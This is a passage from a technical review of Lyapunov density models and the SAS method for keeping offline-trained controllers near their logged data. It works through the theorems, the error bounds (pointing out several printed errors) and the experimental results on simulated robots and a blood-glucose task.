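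Kang and colleagues' ring-shaped data came from the same system, whose natural rotation fits the ring. The computed LDM showed that, for a suitable density level, the agent can circle within the ring. When started inside G_c, the controller that always chooses the action with the lowest G kept the agent circling there. The starting point from which every trajectory leaves the dense region is in D_c but outside G_c.

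Kang and colleagues did these calculations on a grid of 201 × 201 × 101 points, or about four million, which took about a minute on a laptop. The same approach would not work for their hopper, whose state and action together have 15 dimensions, because even ten values per dimension would require 10¹⁵ grid points.

### Density models and Lyapunov functions as special cases

In a static system, where the state never changes, the agent can repeat its present action at the same energy forever. The energy, −log P, therefore meets both conditions and is the maximal LDM. The same is true of any system in which every state-action pair can be followed by one with at least as high a density. In these systems, requiring a minimum density at each step is enough to keep the agent within the data.

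At the other extreme, suppose the density has a single peak at a pair (s_e,a_e), where the action a_e holds the system still in state s_e. The agent can remain at the peak forever, so G* is lowest there and higher everywhere else. Kang and colleagues proved that if an LDM has a unique minimum at such a pair and grows without limit far away, the following is a control Lyapunov function:

W(s) = min over a of G(s,a) − G(s_e,a_e)

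Subtracting the minimum makes W zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. W also does not rise if the agent takes the action with the lowest G in each state, because condition 1 ensures that some action in the next state has an equal or lower G.

W can be discontinuous when the growth and continuity conditions fail. If recorded actions never exceed 0.5 in size in the one-dimensional system above, the agent can remain only between −5 and 5, so W jumps from finite to infinite at the edges of that range. Choi and colleagues likewise list the undiscounted reachability function for continuous-time systems as bounded but not necessarily continuous. Kang and colleagues call G* a maximal LDM only if it is continuous, but the proof of Theorem 5.3 never uses continuity, so a discontinuous G that meets the two LDM conditions still keeps the agent within the data.

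### What the exact guarantee requires

Theorem 5.3 follows directly from its two conditions, so it is useful in practice only if they hold for the real system. Condition 1 concerns the true next state after every pair in G_c. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) observes that classical results on control-invariant sets assume perfectly known dynamics. Theorem 5.3 makes the same assumption. If condition 1 fails at any pair the agent visits, the next state may have no permitted action.

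An error in the density can be less disruptive. If E is too low by at most δ but the rest of the calculation is exact, the guaranteed density falls from c to ce^(−δ). Errors in a learned G are harder to bound because they can violate both conditions.

G_c must also be nonempty, which Theorem 5.3 does not ensure, since the empty set is trivially control-invariant. Suppose a system always alternates between two state-action pairs, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in the data. At c = 0.5, D_c contains only the first pair, and the agent cannot stay there, so G_c is empty. G_c is also empty for every c > 0 if the data come from a finite recording of an agent on the integer line that only moves right.

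Real logs consist of finite runs. In a continuous state space, two runs almost never pass through the same state, so the recorded state-action pairs alone contain no path that continues forever. A path can stay in regions of high density forever only because the density model also assigns density between the recorded points. The infinite-horizon guarantee therefore depends on those interpolated densities being right.

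Even when G_c is not empty, the guarantee applies only if the agent starts in it. Starting in D_c is not enough, as the ring example showed. The maximal LDM gives the best level available from any starting state, which is c = e^(−G*) for the action with the lowest G*. At state 2 on the integer line, that level is 1/104. If the user requires 1/8, the theorem does not apply from that state, and it does not provide a route back to denser data.

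Finally, the controller has to choose a permitted action at every step. Theorem 5.3 guarantees that a familiar continuation exists, but not that any particular controller will follow it. At c = 1/104 on the integer line, the step right from 0 is in G_c because the agent can later stop at 3. A controller that maximises only its immediate reward will instead take action 12 when it reaches 3 and leave the data in one step.

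With an exact LDM, the controller can follow the safe continuation by taking the action with the lowest G at each step, or any other action with G(s,a) ≤ −log c. It needs no memory of earlier steps. Bertsekas proved more generally that if a time-varying rule can keep a system in a region, a fixed rule that depends only on the current state can too.

The constraint also solves the feasibility problem of short-horizon planning. Suppose every pair in an H-step plan lies in G_c. After executing the first action, the planner can keep the other H − 1 actions, and condition 1 guarantees that it can add another permitted action at the end. A permitted plan therefore always exists, even with H = 1. The planner still has to find it, which may be difficult if only a small fraction of the available actions are permitted.

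Later work has sometimes claimed more for LDMs than the theorem supports. In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) use an LDM to select imagined runs that guide a controller towards safer behaviour. They restate condition 1 with a discount and an average over random next states, and conclude that a controller always minimising G cannot leave its set and will converge to an equilibrium.

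For an exact, undiscounted LDM in a deterministic system, the first half of that conclusion is correct. With the discount, G can rise. When the LDM averages over random outcomes, a state-action pair with G = 1 could lead to a value of 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The average is 1, but one run in ten leaves the set where G ≤ 1. Convergence does not follow even in the exact case, because G can stay constant. For example, an agent can circle forever within the data in Kang and colleagues' ring without settling anywhere.

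## Learning the model from data, and what errors do to the guarantee

Computing an exact LDM requires the true density, the true dynamics and a grid fine enough to represent it. None of these is available for the hopper, so Kang and colleagues train a neural network to approximate G from the same logged data they use to train the controller. Kang points out that this network can itself suffer from distribution shift, the problem it is meant to prevent.

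### The training procedure

The algorithm is an *actor-critic* method, a common design in reinforcement learning that trains a value function (the critic) alongside a policy (the actor). Here the critic is G. The actor π tries to output the action with the lowest G in each state, which saves a search over all actions at every update. Training goes as follows:

1. Fit a *normalising flow* to the logged state-action pairs. This is a network that turns a simple distribution into a complicated one through invertible steps, so it can give a density for any pair. The negative logarithm of that density is the learned energy E.
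2. Label each logged pair with its energy. For the hopper and a simulated lunar lander, pairs at which a run ended early, for example in a fall, instead get a log density three standard deviations below the lowest in the log.
3. For each logged transition, move G(s,a) towards max{E(s,a), γG(s′,π(s′))}.
4. Adjust π to lower G(s,π(s)) in logged states, with a bonus for varied actions.
5. Add a conservative term to the loss in step 3, which raises G at random actions and at actions from π.

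Steps 3 to 5 repeat (3 million times for the hopper). They need no dynamics model because each logged transition contains the true next state.

The relabelling in step 2 marks falls as unfamiliar however common they are in the log, so G partly predicts failure in these two tasks.

Steps 1 and 2 use only logged pairs. Step 3 takes the next state from the log but the next action from π, which may never have been tried in that state. Step 4 has the same problem with π's action in the current state, and step 5 queries unlogged actions by design. Because π minimizes over actions, it picks out underestimates, whereas the maximum in ordinary Q-learning picks out overestimates.

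On the integer line, an underestimate can hide the trap at state 3. The data contain no step back from 3, so that action's true energy is infinite, but training never fits G there and the network might output 1. The target for the step from 2 to 3 would then be max{log 8, 1} = log 8, which is just that step's energy. G's values at earlier states would not reflect the trap either, and G would be no better than a density model.

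Kang and colleagues guard against underestimates of G in two ways. They train two copies of G and use the larger of their two values in the target, so an underestimate does harm only if both copies share it. They also add a conservative term, which is meant to raise G at the actions π is likely to choose. They adapted this term from conservative Q-learning by reversing a sign, but the printed formula, −β log Σ exp G(s,a), mostly raises G at the wrong actions. If two actions have G = 1 and G = 5, it puts 98% of its upward push on the second, which π would avoid anyway. The mirror image of the original term, β log Σ exp(−G(s,a)), puts 98% on the first. Other formulas in the appendix treat high values as familiar, so the code may well have stored −G, for which the original term is correct.

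A simpler safeguard is to replace G with max{G, E} inside the training target. The target contains E only at logged pairs, so training does not enforce G ≥ E at other actions, although the second LDM condition requires it. The flow can compute E anywhere, and the proofs of the error bounds replace the learned G with max{G, E}, but the constraint listed for the experiments uses G alone. In the example above, taking the maximum in the target would have preserved the warning, provided that the flow gave the unrecorded step a low density.

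### What the discount does

With γ = 1, a learned G can drift upwards. On the integer line, staying at −3 has an energy of log 8 ≈ 2.08, and the next pair is the same pair. If each round of fitting adds an error of 0.001, that error carries over into the next target, and after 1,000 rounds G is too high by 1. With γ = 0.99, the value carried over is 0.99 × 2.08 ≈ 2.06. This is below the energy, so the maximum equals the energy and the error stays at 0.001. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* proved in 2018 that a closely related discounted backup for physical safety is a contraction.

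However, a positive G may rise by a factor of 1/γ at each step, so even with perfect learning, a limit of c guarantees a density of only c^(1/γ^t) after t steps. For c = 1/8 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed density is 0.0034 after 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.0026 after ten steps and about 4 × 10⁻⁸ after 20. Kang and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for a blood-glucose task and γ = 1 for the hopper and the lunar lander.

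They say the discount counts distant densities as lower than they are, but this is true only for densities above 1. It counts densities below 1 as higher than they are.

Densities above 1 are common in continuous spaces. A uniform distribution over a box with sides of 0.5 in each of 15 dimensions has a density of 2¹⁵, or 32,768, and hence an energy of −10.4. Without a discount this is harmless, because a change of units adds the same constant to E and G and leaves the permitted sets the same. With a discount, the units matter. If G is negative, the condition γG(s′,a′) ≤ G(s,a) requires it to become more negative at every step, which cannot continue forever if the density is bounded. The discounted G therefore settles at exactly 0 wherever the agent can keep the density at or above 1 forever. The set G ≤ −log c is then empty for every c above 1, even where the agent could stay at that density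 indefinitely.

At a density of exactly 1, by contrast, the discount causes no problem. If every future eventually falls below that density, the discounted G is positive, apart from limiting cases like the unlimited corridors above. Otherwise it is at most 0. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* found the same pattern in a 2026 test on a simple mechanical system, where the discounted and undiscounted values differed but the lines where they crossed zero were well aligned.

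A user who fixes c in advance can avoid this problem by training on E + log c, which is at most 0 exactly when the density is at least c. The set where the resulting G is at most 0 is then invariant for any γ. However, each new c requires retraining, and the result is sensitive to fitting errors. Choi and colleagues note that the corresponding safety value is flat at zero throughout the invariant set. If the integer line's trap were 300 steps away, the first step towards it would have a value of about 0.13 with γ = 0.99, while a safe step would have a value of exactly 0. A small fitting error could reverse their order. *Contract2Reach* (2026) instead obtains a contraction from the way it discretises the undiscounted safety equation, so its solution converges to the original value.

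### How fitting errors spread

Proposition 8.2 bounds the error of the learned G after K rounds. Let Ĝ* be the exact solution of the discounted backup for the learned energy E. In each round, a network fits the targets with some average error, where the average weights each pair by its data density. Let ε be the largest of these averages. Then

average |Ĝ_K − Ĝ*| ≤ Rε / (1 − γ) + γ^K · max |E − Ĝ*|

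The second term comes from starting at E, and with γ = 0.99 it shrinks by a factor of more than 10,000 in 1,000 rounds. The first term adds up the fitting errors. A backup passes the error at the next pair to the current pair, multiplied by γ, and each round then adds at most ε of new error. The total is at most Rε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Rε/(1 − γ), where the *recoverability factor* R is needed because an error can move from a rare pair to a common one.

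Kang and colleagues define R as the largest value of P(s_T,a_T)/P(s₀,a₀) along any possible path. This measures how much the density can rise, so a large R means that an agent can get from rare state-action pairs back to common ones. But their proof uses the inequality P(s₀,a₀) ≤ R·P(s_t,a_t), which bounds how much the density can fall, and the proposition is false with R as printed.

A system with two states and one action shows this. State X leads to Y, and Y leads to itself. X makes up 99% of the data and Y 1%. Suppose each round fits X perfectly but adds 0.1 to the target at Y, so ε = 0.001. The density never rises along a path, so the printed R is 1, and with γ = 0.99 the bound on the average error is 0.1. But over many rounds G at Y climbs from 4.6 to 10, G at X rises to 99% of that, and the average error reaches 5.3. Each round's average error is small because Y is rare in the data,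 but every run ends in Y. Reversing the ratio gives R = 99 and a bound of 9.9, which holds.

Even the reversed ratio can be too small, because it ignores how many pairs lead to the same pair. On the integer line, the largest positive density is 13 times the smallest, so R = 13 in either direction if only recorded pairs count. But an agent that starts with any of the three steps to the right and then follows the recorded path ends up staying at 3. Those three steps and staying at 3 together make up 40/104 of the data, while staying at 3 has a density of only 1/104. The proof therefore needs a factor of at least 40.

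Factors of this kind, called *concentrability coefficients*, are standard in the theory of learned value functions. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) defines one as the increase in mean-squared error from the data distribution to the distribution that a given policy produces. A coefficient can cover a single policy or all policies. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the single-policy assumption much weaker and notes that the all-policy version requires highly exploratory data. R is closer to the all-policy version because it allows any sequence of actions, including, for the hopper, sequences that throw the robot to the ground.

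Remark 8.3 replaces R with a one-step factor r and gives the bound

average |Ĝ_K − Ĝ*| ≤ ε / (1 − rγ) + (rγ)^K · average |E − Ĝ*|, for γ < 1/r

The text describes r as the largest decrease in density in a single step, but the formula measures the largest increase. By the formula, r is 1 both on the integer line and in the two-state system, where the bound is again 0.1 and again wrong. The proof needs the decrease described in the text. On the integer line, the density falls by a factor of 13 between the last step to the right and staying at 3, so γ would have to be below 1/13. G could then rise 13-fold in a single step, which leaves almost nothing of the long-term guarantee.

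Remark 8.4 allows γ = 1 under a different assumption. After K_fin steps, however the agent acts, it must be in a region where G exceeds E by a negligible amount ε_fin, so no later trap remains to be discovered. Kang and colleagues suggest that stable systems may meet this condition. Training can then stop after K_fin rounds, and the average error is at most R·K_fin·ε + ε_fin. Without a discount, each additional round can add to the error, so more rounds are not better.

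### From average error to guaranteed density

Proposition 8.5 converts the average error into a statement about a particular run. It assumes that the learned energy differs from −log P by at most ε_p everywhere, and that P is a probability over discrete pairs. If the agent takes an action with a learned G of at most −log c, then for every t some sequence of later actions gives

log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ γ^(−t) · [log c − Rε e^(ε_p) / (c(1 − γ))] − ε_p

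The proof begins at the first state-action pair, where the learned energy is at most −log c, so the pair's true probability is at least ce^(−ε_p). The average error is at least the error at this pair times the pair's probability, so dividing the average by ce^(−ε_p) bounds the error at this pair. This gives an upper limit on the exact discounted value Ĝ*, and by definition some future trajectory keeps its discounted energy within that limit. Removing the discount at step t multiplies the limit by γ^(−t).

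With γ = 1 and the assumption in Remark 8.4, the bound becomes

log P(s_t,a_t) ≥ log c − (R·K_fin·ε + ε_fin) e^(ε_p) / c − ε_p

Kang and colleagues give no numerical example, but we can work one out on the integer line. We set R = 13, c = 1/8 and γ = 0.99, assume an exact density model, and exclude the actions at state 3 that lead to states without data, where G is infinite. For the undiscounted bound, we use K_fin = H + 2 = 5, as they do, and ε_fin = 0.

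| Average fitting error ε | Discounted bound, at once | Discounted bound, after 100 steps | Undiscounted bound, at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.0034 | 0.125 |
| 0.00001 | 0.113 | 0.0026 | 0.124 |
| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.074 |

The discounted bound multiplies an error by 13, by 8 and by 100, so an error of 0.001, which is small next to energies of 2 to 5, immediately lowers the guaranteed log density by 10.4 units. The undiscounted bound multiplies the same error by 13, by 8 and by 5, a reduction of 0.52 units. With the corrected factor of 40 in place of 13, the immediate reduction under the discounted bound grows to 32 units, and the undiscounted guarantee falls from 0.074 to 0.025.

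These undiscounted guarantees are still useful. No pair on the integer line has a density between 1/104 and 1/8, so any guarantee above 1/104 ensures a path that keeps the density at 1/8. The discounted bound is much more pessimistic than the behaviour of the model it describes. It is below 1/104 from the 80th step onwards, even with no fitting error, but a controller with the exact discounted G would still avoid the trap, because the first step to the right has a value of 4.51, above the limit of 2.08.

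The proposition has two advantages over the guarantee for a density limit inside a short-horizon planner. It applies at every t, not only up to the planning horizon, and it needs no smoothness assumptions.

To avoid the decay over time, Kang and colleagues also bound the difference between predicted and actual discounted reward, in Corollary 8.6. It compares one-step reward predictions, made from the states the agent visits, with the rewards received, and assumes each prediction error is at most ε_r/√P(s,a). The corollary breaks down when the model is accurate. With c = 1/2, ε_r = 0.1, γ = 0.99, a run of 100 steps and no other errors, it gives an upper bound of −159 on the absolute difference, which is impossible. This happens because the proof uses the inequality 1/√x ≤ 1 − log x for every x above about 0.08, but the inequality fails for every x above 1. Adding up the assumed errors directly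 would avoid the problem.

### When the bounds are informative

The discounted bound weakens the guarantee by less than one unit of log density at the start only if ε is below about c(1 − γ)/R, which is roughly 0.0001 on the integer line. In larger systems c is usually much smaller, because the probability is spread over more pairs. If the hopper's data fell evenly into a million cells, c could be at most one in a million, and even with R = 1 and γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below 10⁻⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent differences that small between numbers around 10.

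The available theory cannot show that ε is small either. Kang and colleagues cite a standard result that bounds it by

12·E_max·√(log(|𝒢|²K/δ)) / √|D|

plus a term for what the network cannot represent. E_max is the highest energy in the data, |D| the number of transitions, |𝒢| the number of functions the network can express and δ the permitted chance of failure. The hopper's network for G has about 70,000 weights. At 32 bits each, log |𝒢| is about 1.6 million, and with 8.5 million transitions the bound comes to about seven times E_max. A network that output nothing but zeros would do better. A user can estimate ε from transitions held back from training, but no such test measures R, which depends on where future controllers might go.

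In continuous spaces the difficulty is more basic. A single pair has zero probability, so the average error does not bound the error at any one point. Remark C.6 offers a partial substitute by bounding the volume in which large errors can occur. If the average error is m, then pairs with an error of at least x and a density of at least c occupy a volume of at most m/(xc). (The printed formula leaves c out of one of its two terms.)

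A controller may still find that region. The hopper's planner draws 1,024 candidate actions at every step. If one candidate in 1,000 has a badly underestimated G, the planner has a 64% chance of drawing at least one at any given step. It will choose that action if its predicted reward is the highest, and predicted rewards are least reliable for unfamiliar actions. Such actions have almost no weight in an average over the log.

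The same confusion affects the version of Proposition 8.5 that relaxes the assumption about density errors. This version allows the learned energy to be wrong by more than ε_p on a fraction δ_p of the state-action space, and the guarantee supposedly holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ_p. That probability would follow if the relevant state-action pairs were drawn uniformly at random from the space, but the controller selects them because they pass a test based on the learned energy.

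*Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (Haußmann, Çelikok and Kandemir, 2026) proves how serious the gap between the two kinds of error is for reward-based value functions. A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value puts all its probability on one action per state, while noisy data spread probability over a continuous range of actions. The density ratio between the two is therefore infinite, and so is every concentrability coefficient of this type. An LDM whose policy exactly minimizes G has the same problem, so the corrected R would be infinite for the hopper.

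Their remedy is to assume that errors vary smoothly, so that accuracy at logged points carries over to nearby ones. The amount of data needed then grows steeply with the number of dimensions. With deterministic dynamics, d_S state dimensions and d_A action dimensions, the loss shrinks as N^(−1/(d_S+d_A+2)) for N transitions, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on that exponent in the worst case if its data come from restarts spread across the state space. For a system of the hopper's size the exponent is 1/17, so halving the loss would take 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as much data. Haußmann and colleagues do not analyse the LDM backup, and real systems may be far easier than the worst case. But their result suggests that more careful error accounting alone would not make Proposition 8.2 a useful bound for the hopper.

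Han and colleagues consider it a drawback that G must be trained until it converges, so they instead score imagined runs from a pretrained model. They bound the probability that the run they select leaves the permitted set. For N imagined runs of T steps, the first part of their bound is the ratio of the average energy to a threshold, raised to the power NT. This part shrinks as the runs get longer, even though a longer run has more chances to cross the threshold. The exponent would be right for the probability that all NT steps exceed the threshold independently, which is much lower than the probability that each run has at least one bad step. Even a corrected bound would cover only the imagined run, and the real one may differ.

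Proposition 8.5 also does not show that a controller can find the path it guarantees. That path keeps the exact discounted value low, but the controller can check only the learned value. If the check uses max{G, E}, every action that passes has a true density of at least ce^(−ε_p), however wrong G is, because the bound depends only on the energy E. Errors in G affect whether any action will pass at the next step. The guaranteed path may have a density well below c, in which case its actions can fail the check. If no action passes, the controller must still act, and the proposition does not identify a safe choice.

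## Controllers that use a Lyapunov density model, and how they performed

Kang and colleagues used the learned G in the same kind of short-horizon planner that fails on the integer line. The planner still looks for the H actions with the highest total reward, but every step of the plan must now satisfy

G(s_t,a_t) ≤ −log c

A learned dynamics model predicts the states in the plan. Because G already takes the future into account, the horizon can be very short, and Kang and colleagues set H = 1 in all their experiments. At each time step, the controller does the following:

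1. It draws candidate actions at random (1,024 of them for the hopper).
2. It discards every candidate with G(s,a) above −log c.
3. It predicts the next state for each remaining candidate and executes the one with the best predicted reward.
4. If no candidate passes, it executes the action of π, the policy trained alongside G to find the action with the lowest G.

With H = 1, step 2 evaluates G only at the real current state, so errors in the dynamics model cannot affect which actions pass. Longer plans lose this advantage because they require checking predicted states. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), which plans over several steps with a different learned constraint, acknowledges that its planner enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment.

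The fallback in step 4 matters because random sampling can miss a small set of permitted actions. If one candidate in 1,000 would pass, 1,024 draws will include no passing candidate 36% of the time. If G is exact, the fallback is safe whenever the previous action passed, because π then picks an action that keeps G from rising.

Kang and colleagues also gave the density-limited controller a fallback, but trained it to pick the highest-density action in the current state. On the integer line, such a policy does not favor going left from 0, because both steps have a density of 1/8. Their G values differ, at log 8 for the step left and log 104 for the step right.

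G does not depend on the task. The hopper had five possible target positions, and one G served for all of them.

### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold c permits many actions, including some for which the dynamics model is wrong. Raising c protects against those errors but may rule out actions the task requires. Kang and colleagues express the threshold as the percentage of logged pairs it excludes, so a threshold of 50 excludes the half of the log with the worst G values.

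With a threshold of 0, the hopper fell over, much as it did with no constraint. At 50 it hopped to the target, and at 100 it stood still. Kang attributes the fall to excessive model exploitation and the standstill to too much caution. At 100, almost no candidate can pass, so the fallback policy probably chose nearly every action. Standing still makes sense for a policy that minimises G, because the experts in the log sometimes stopped and a hopper can stay in familiar states indefinitely by standing.

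Errors in G also affect how strict the threshold needs to be. For the integer line, Kang and colleagues show that a planner with a learned, undiscounted G avoids the trap if some plan passes the constraint and

c ≥ R(H + 2)ε + (density at the trap)

Here the density model is exact, ε is the average fitting error and R is the recoverability factor. With H = 3, R = 13, c = 1/8 and a trap density of 1/104, the condition allows an average error of up to about 0.0018. With the corrected value R = 40, it allows up to about 0.0006.

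No such calculation is available for the hopper, so the user has to try different thresholds. Kang and colleagues ran the controller at each one, which someone who has only logged data cannot do.

A percentile of the logged data can at least provide a starting point. *LePlanner* (2026), a planner for world models, penalises short blocks of actions that are less familiar in their context than 95% of the logged blocks. This density penalty doesn't use a Lyapunov density model, so the approach that Kang and colleagues criticised in 2022 is still in use.

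### The 2022 experiments

Kang and colleagues tested the controller on three simulated tasks, one of which was controlling a patient's blood glucose. The data for that task came from a standard feedback controller that adjusted the patient's insulin to hold glucose near 140, within a safe range of 100 to 180.

| | Hopper | Lunar lander | Blood glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged transitions | 8,499,511 | 1,650,022 | 1 million |
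| Numbers in state and action | 12 and 3 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
| Source of the log | Noisy experts hopping or stopping | Noisy expert landing at random places | Feedback controller |
| Task | Reach one of five positions | Land on one of two pads | Keep glucose near 140 |
| Test runs per method | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Candidate actions per step | 1,024 | 8,000 | 1,024 |
| Discount γ in training G | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

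The experiments compared the LDM constraint with three alternatives: a limit on the learned density, a limit on the disagreement among five separately trained dynamics models (the *ensemble*), and no constraint. Each method was trained with five random seeds, and the results were published as charts of medians and quartiles.

The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The density and ensemble limits improved on it, and the LDM constraint performed best on every task. The charts show each method's reward at its own best threshold and its total reward over a range of thresholds. The total favours methods that are less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

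The percentile scale makes the comparison fairer. At a threshold of 50, for example, every method accepts half of the logged pairs, so no method gains an advantage by accepting more of them. The methods can still differ in how many untried candidate actions they accept.

The experiments omit some natural baselines, including offline reinforcement learning algorithms such as conservative Q-learning and a policy that imitates the logged actions. Kang and colleagues argue that imitation would not work for the hopper, because different targets require different behaviour. That argument does not apply to the glucose task, where the logged controller already pursued the planner's target of 140. The appendix also mentions a fourth task, involving a ventilator, but the paper reports no results for it.

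### Whether foresight about density explains the result

Kang and colleagues attribute the LDM's advantage to its accounting for both the data distribution and the system's dynamics. This is plausible, but several features of the experiments make it hard to isolate that cause.

The hopper's falls under the unconstrained planner could be due to the planner's one-step horizon as well as model exploitation. The reward is minus the hopper's distance from the target, and a hopper that throws itself towards the target may be closer to it on the next step than one that crouches to prepare a hop. An unconstrained one-step planner could therefore fall over even with a perfect dynamics model. Kang and colleagues did not run the planner with the true simulator, so their results do not separate the two explanations.

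The short horizon also puts the density limit at its greatest disadvantage. If the limit had been applied over the 10 or 20 steps that planners typically looked ahead at the time, it might have ruled out many of the hopper's dangerous moves, but the experiments do not test this.

Success was also difficult to measure. Kang and colleagues wanted to know how often a controller left the data distribution, but found no clearly objective way to decide whether a run had stayed within it. They instead used the *failure rate*, the share of runs that ended in a fall, a crash or a dangerous glucose level, reasoning that most logged state-action pairs come from states that have not failed.

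A controller can succeed at the task after leaving the data, or fail while staying within it. For example, a hopper can balance in a posture that the log does not contain, or fall in a way that the log does contain. Such falls may not be rare, since Kang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 to the experts' actions, and the hopper's torques normally range only from −1 to 1.

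The hand labels that mark early terminations as unfamiliar in the hopper and lander data add to this problem, because the LDM backup carries their effect back to earlier states. The density limit used the flow model directly and, as described, did not receive these labels. Since the experiment measured failure, the LDM had information about the measured outcome on these two tasks that the other methods lacked.

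Kang and colleagues relabelled only early terminations, such as falls. A good argument for treating these specially is that an LDM concerns the whole future and the log contains nothing after a fall, so whatever follows is unfamiliar. But the log also contains nothing after a run that stops at its time limit. G is therefore trained on labels that mark which endings were failures, as well as where the data stop.

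Unlike the other two tasks, the glucose task had no hand labels, and the LDM still did best. But it is also the smallest task, with a state of two numbers, and its discount of 0.9 leaves almost no theoretical guarantee after about 20 steps.

Testing an LDM without the labels and a density limit with them would help separate the explanations. Recording the estimated density along each test run would measure distribution shift more directly, although the density model can be wrong far from the data.

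### SAS: steering a pretrained agent with imagined runs

Kang and colleagues suggested using LDMs with other kinds of controllers, including ones that imitate logged behaviour. Han and colleagues adapted the idea to a *Decision Transformer* (DT), a network that treats control as sequence prediction. A DT predicts the next action from recent states, recent actions and a desired total reward.

Their method, SAS (Self-Alignment for Safety), leaves the trained network unchanged and gives it a *prompt*, a short sequence of state-action pairs that the network processes as if they had just happened. Han and colleagues also add a component that predicts the next state, so the network can simulate whole runs.

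SAS measures familiarity by *occupancy* ρ̂(s,a), the expected number of times the agent visits a pair in its imagined runs, with later visits discounted. The energy is E(s,a) = −log ρ̂(s,a). Before a real run begins, SAS builds the prompt as follows:

1. It imagines five runs from the starting state and computes the energy at each step.
2. It picks the run with the lowest peak energy. The five state-action pairs ending at that peak become a provisional prompt.
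3. With this prompt in place, it imagines five more runs. It picks the one with the most steps on which a function called G_SAS does not rise.
4. The five pairs ending at that run's energy peak become the final prompt.

Steps 1 and 2 roughly approximate, by sampling, the formula for the maximal LDM, which also selects the future with the lowest peak. However, the prompt is taken from the moments leading up to the chosen run's least familiar point, not from its most familiar part.

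Another difference is that the LDM-constrained planner checks every action before executing it, whereas SAS only influences the network through the prompt. Once the real run starts, nothing stops the SAS agent from taking an unfamiliar action, so even an exact G would not guarantee that the run stays within the data.

### How well SAS worked

The main tests used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a simple robot or car reaches a goal, pushes a box or presses buttons. Touching a hazard adds to the run's total cost, which has a limit of 20, 40 or 80. Han and colleagues divide the total cost by the limit, so a score above 1 means the agent exceeded the limit.

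The table shows their average scores over 12 tasks. Each task's score is an average over 20 runs, three random seeds and the three limits. The *Constrained Decision Transformer* (CDT) is a version of the DT that also learns from the logged costs.

| Agent | Reward | Cost | Runs with any cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT alone | 0.37 | 1.24 | 89% |
| DT with a random imagined prompt | 0.39 | 1.13 | 90% |
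| DT with a prompt from the run with the highest peak energy | 0.37 | 1.17 | 88% |
| DT with SAS | 0.40 | 1.03 | 87% |
| CDT alone | 0.39 | 1.18 | not given |
| CDT with SAS | 0.39 | 0.90 | not given |

SAS reduced the DT's cost on 11 of the 12 tasks without lowering its average reward. The largest change was on PointGoal2, a navigation task, where the cost fell from 2.63 to 1.78 and the reward rose from 0.38 to 0.65. But the share of runs that touched a hazard at least once hardly changed.

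A random prompt achieved more than half of the reduction in average cost, and even the prompt chosen for high energy achieved more than a third, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving the network any imagined prompt at all. Selecting the prompt also helps, since SAS had a lower cost than each of these alternatives on 11 of the 12 tasks. Han and colleagues write that random prompts often had a higher cost than the plain DT in half of the tasks, but their table shows this for only three.

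SAS brought the CDT's average cost below the limit, though the cost on three tasks stayed above it. An agent that copied only the safe logged runs had a lower cost, 0.60, but a reward of 0.15. Han and colleagues did not compare SAS with an LDM-constrained planner, so the results do not show which uses the idea better.

They also tested SAS on simulated walking robots, where a run counted as a failure if it ended early, for example because the robot fell. The tests used logs from expert agents and from partially trained "medium" agents.

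| Robot and log | Failures, DT alone | Failures, DT with SAS | Reward, DT alone | Reward, DT with SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert | 5% | 3% | 110.7 | 110.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 100% | 100% | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| Two-legged walker, expert | 0% | 0% | 107.7 | 107.7 |
| Two-legged walker, medium | 54% | 46% | 82.2 | 89.5 |
| Humanoid, expert | 20% | 10% | 98.5 | 103.5 |
| Humanoid, medium | 97% | 87% | 40.5 | 50.6 |

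The medium hopper still failed on every run. This would be expected if the log contained many falls, because steering the agent towards familiar behaviour could not then keep it upright.

Han and colleagues varied the method's settings on three Safety Gymnasium tasks. Removing steps 3 and 4 raised the cost on all three. Imagining 100 runs instead of five made little difference overall, though it raised the cost on one task. They warn that imagining too many runs can favour extremely familiar regions too strongly and so reduce the reward. Joining five prompt segments also raised the cost. Changing the prompt length, the number of steps used to estimate the energy or the network size had no consistent effect.

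### Problems with the theory behind SAS

The first change from Kang and colleagues' theory is in how the energy measures familiarity. An LDM uses the density of the logged data, whereas SAS uses the agent's occupancy in imagined rollouts. If the network wrongly predicts that a car can drive through a wall, and the car often does so in these rollouts, the states beyond the wall have high occupancy and low energy, although the log contains none of them.

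Han and colleagues connect the two quantities by assuming that, at every pair, the best policy's imagined occupancy is at most a constant D times the data density. This assumption rules out the car beyond the wall, but SAS does not check that it holds. The assumption is also about the best policy, which may differ from the pretrained one.

Their definition of an LDM also differs in requiring G to be zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else, a condition that Kang and colleagues deliberately dropped. A hopper running forwards is never at an equilibrium, so it would have to stop doing its task to converge to one. The definition also omits the condition G ≥ E, so the listed conditions alone allow an unfamiliar pair to have a low G, although their version of the backup restores a link to the energy.

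The remaining condition, the discounted one, allows G to rise, although Han and colleagues interpret it as ruling this out. With γ = 0.99, G could grow by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 steps while meeting the condition at every step.

The function that SAS uses to compare runs introduces a further problem. In words, its formula is

G_SAS(s,a) = (lowest achievable peak energy) − E(s,a)

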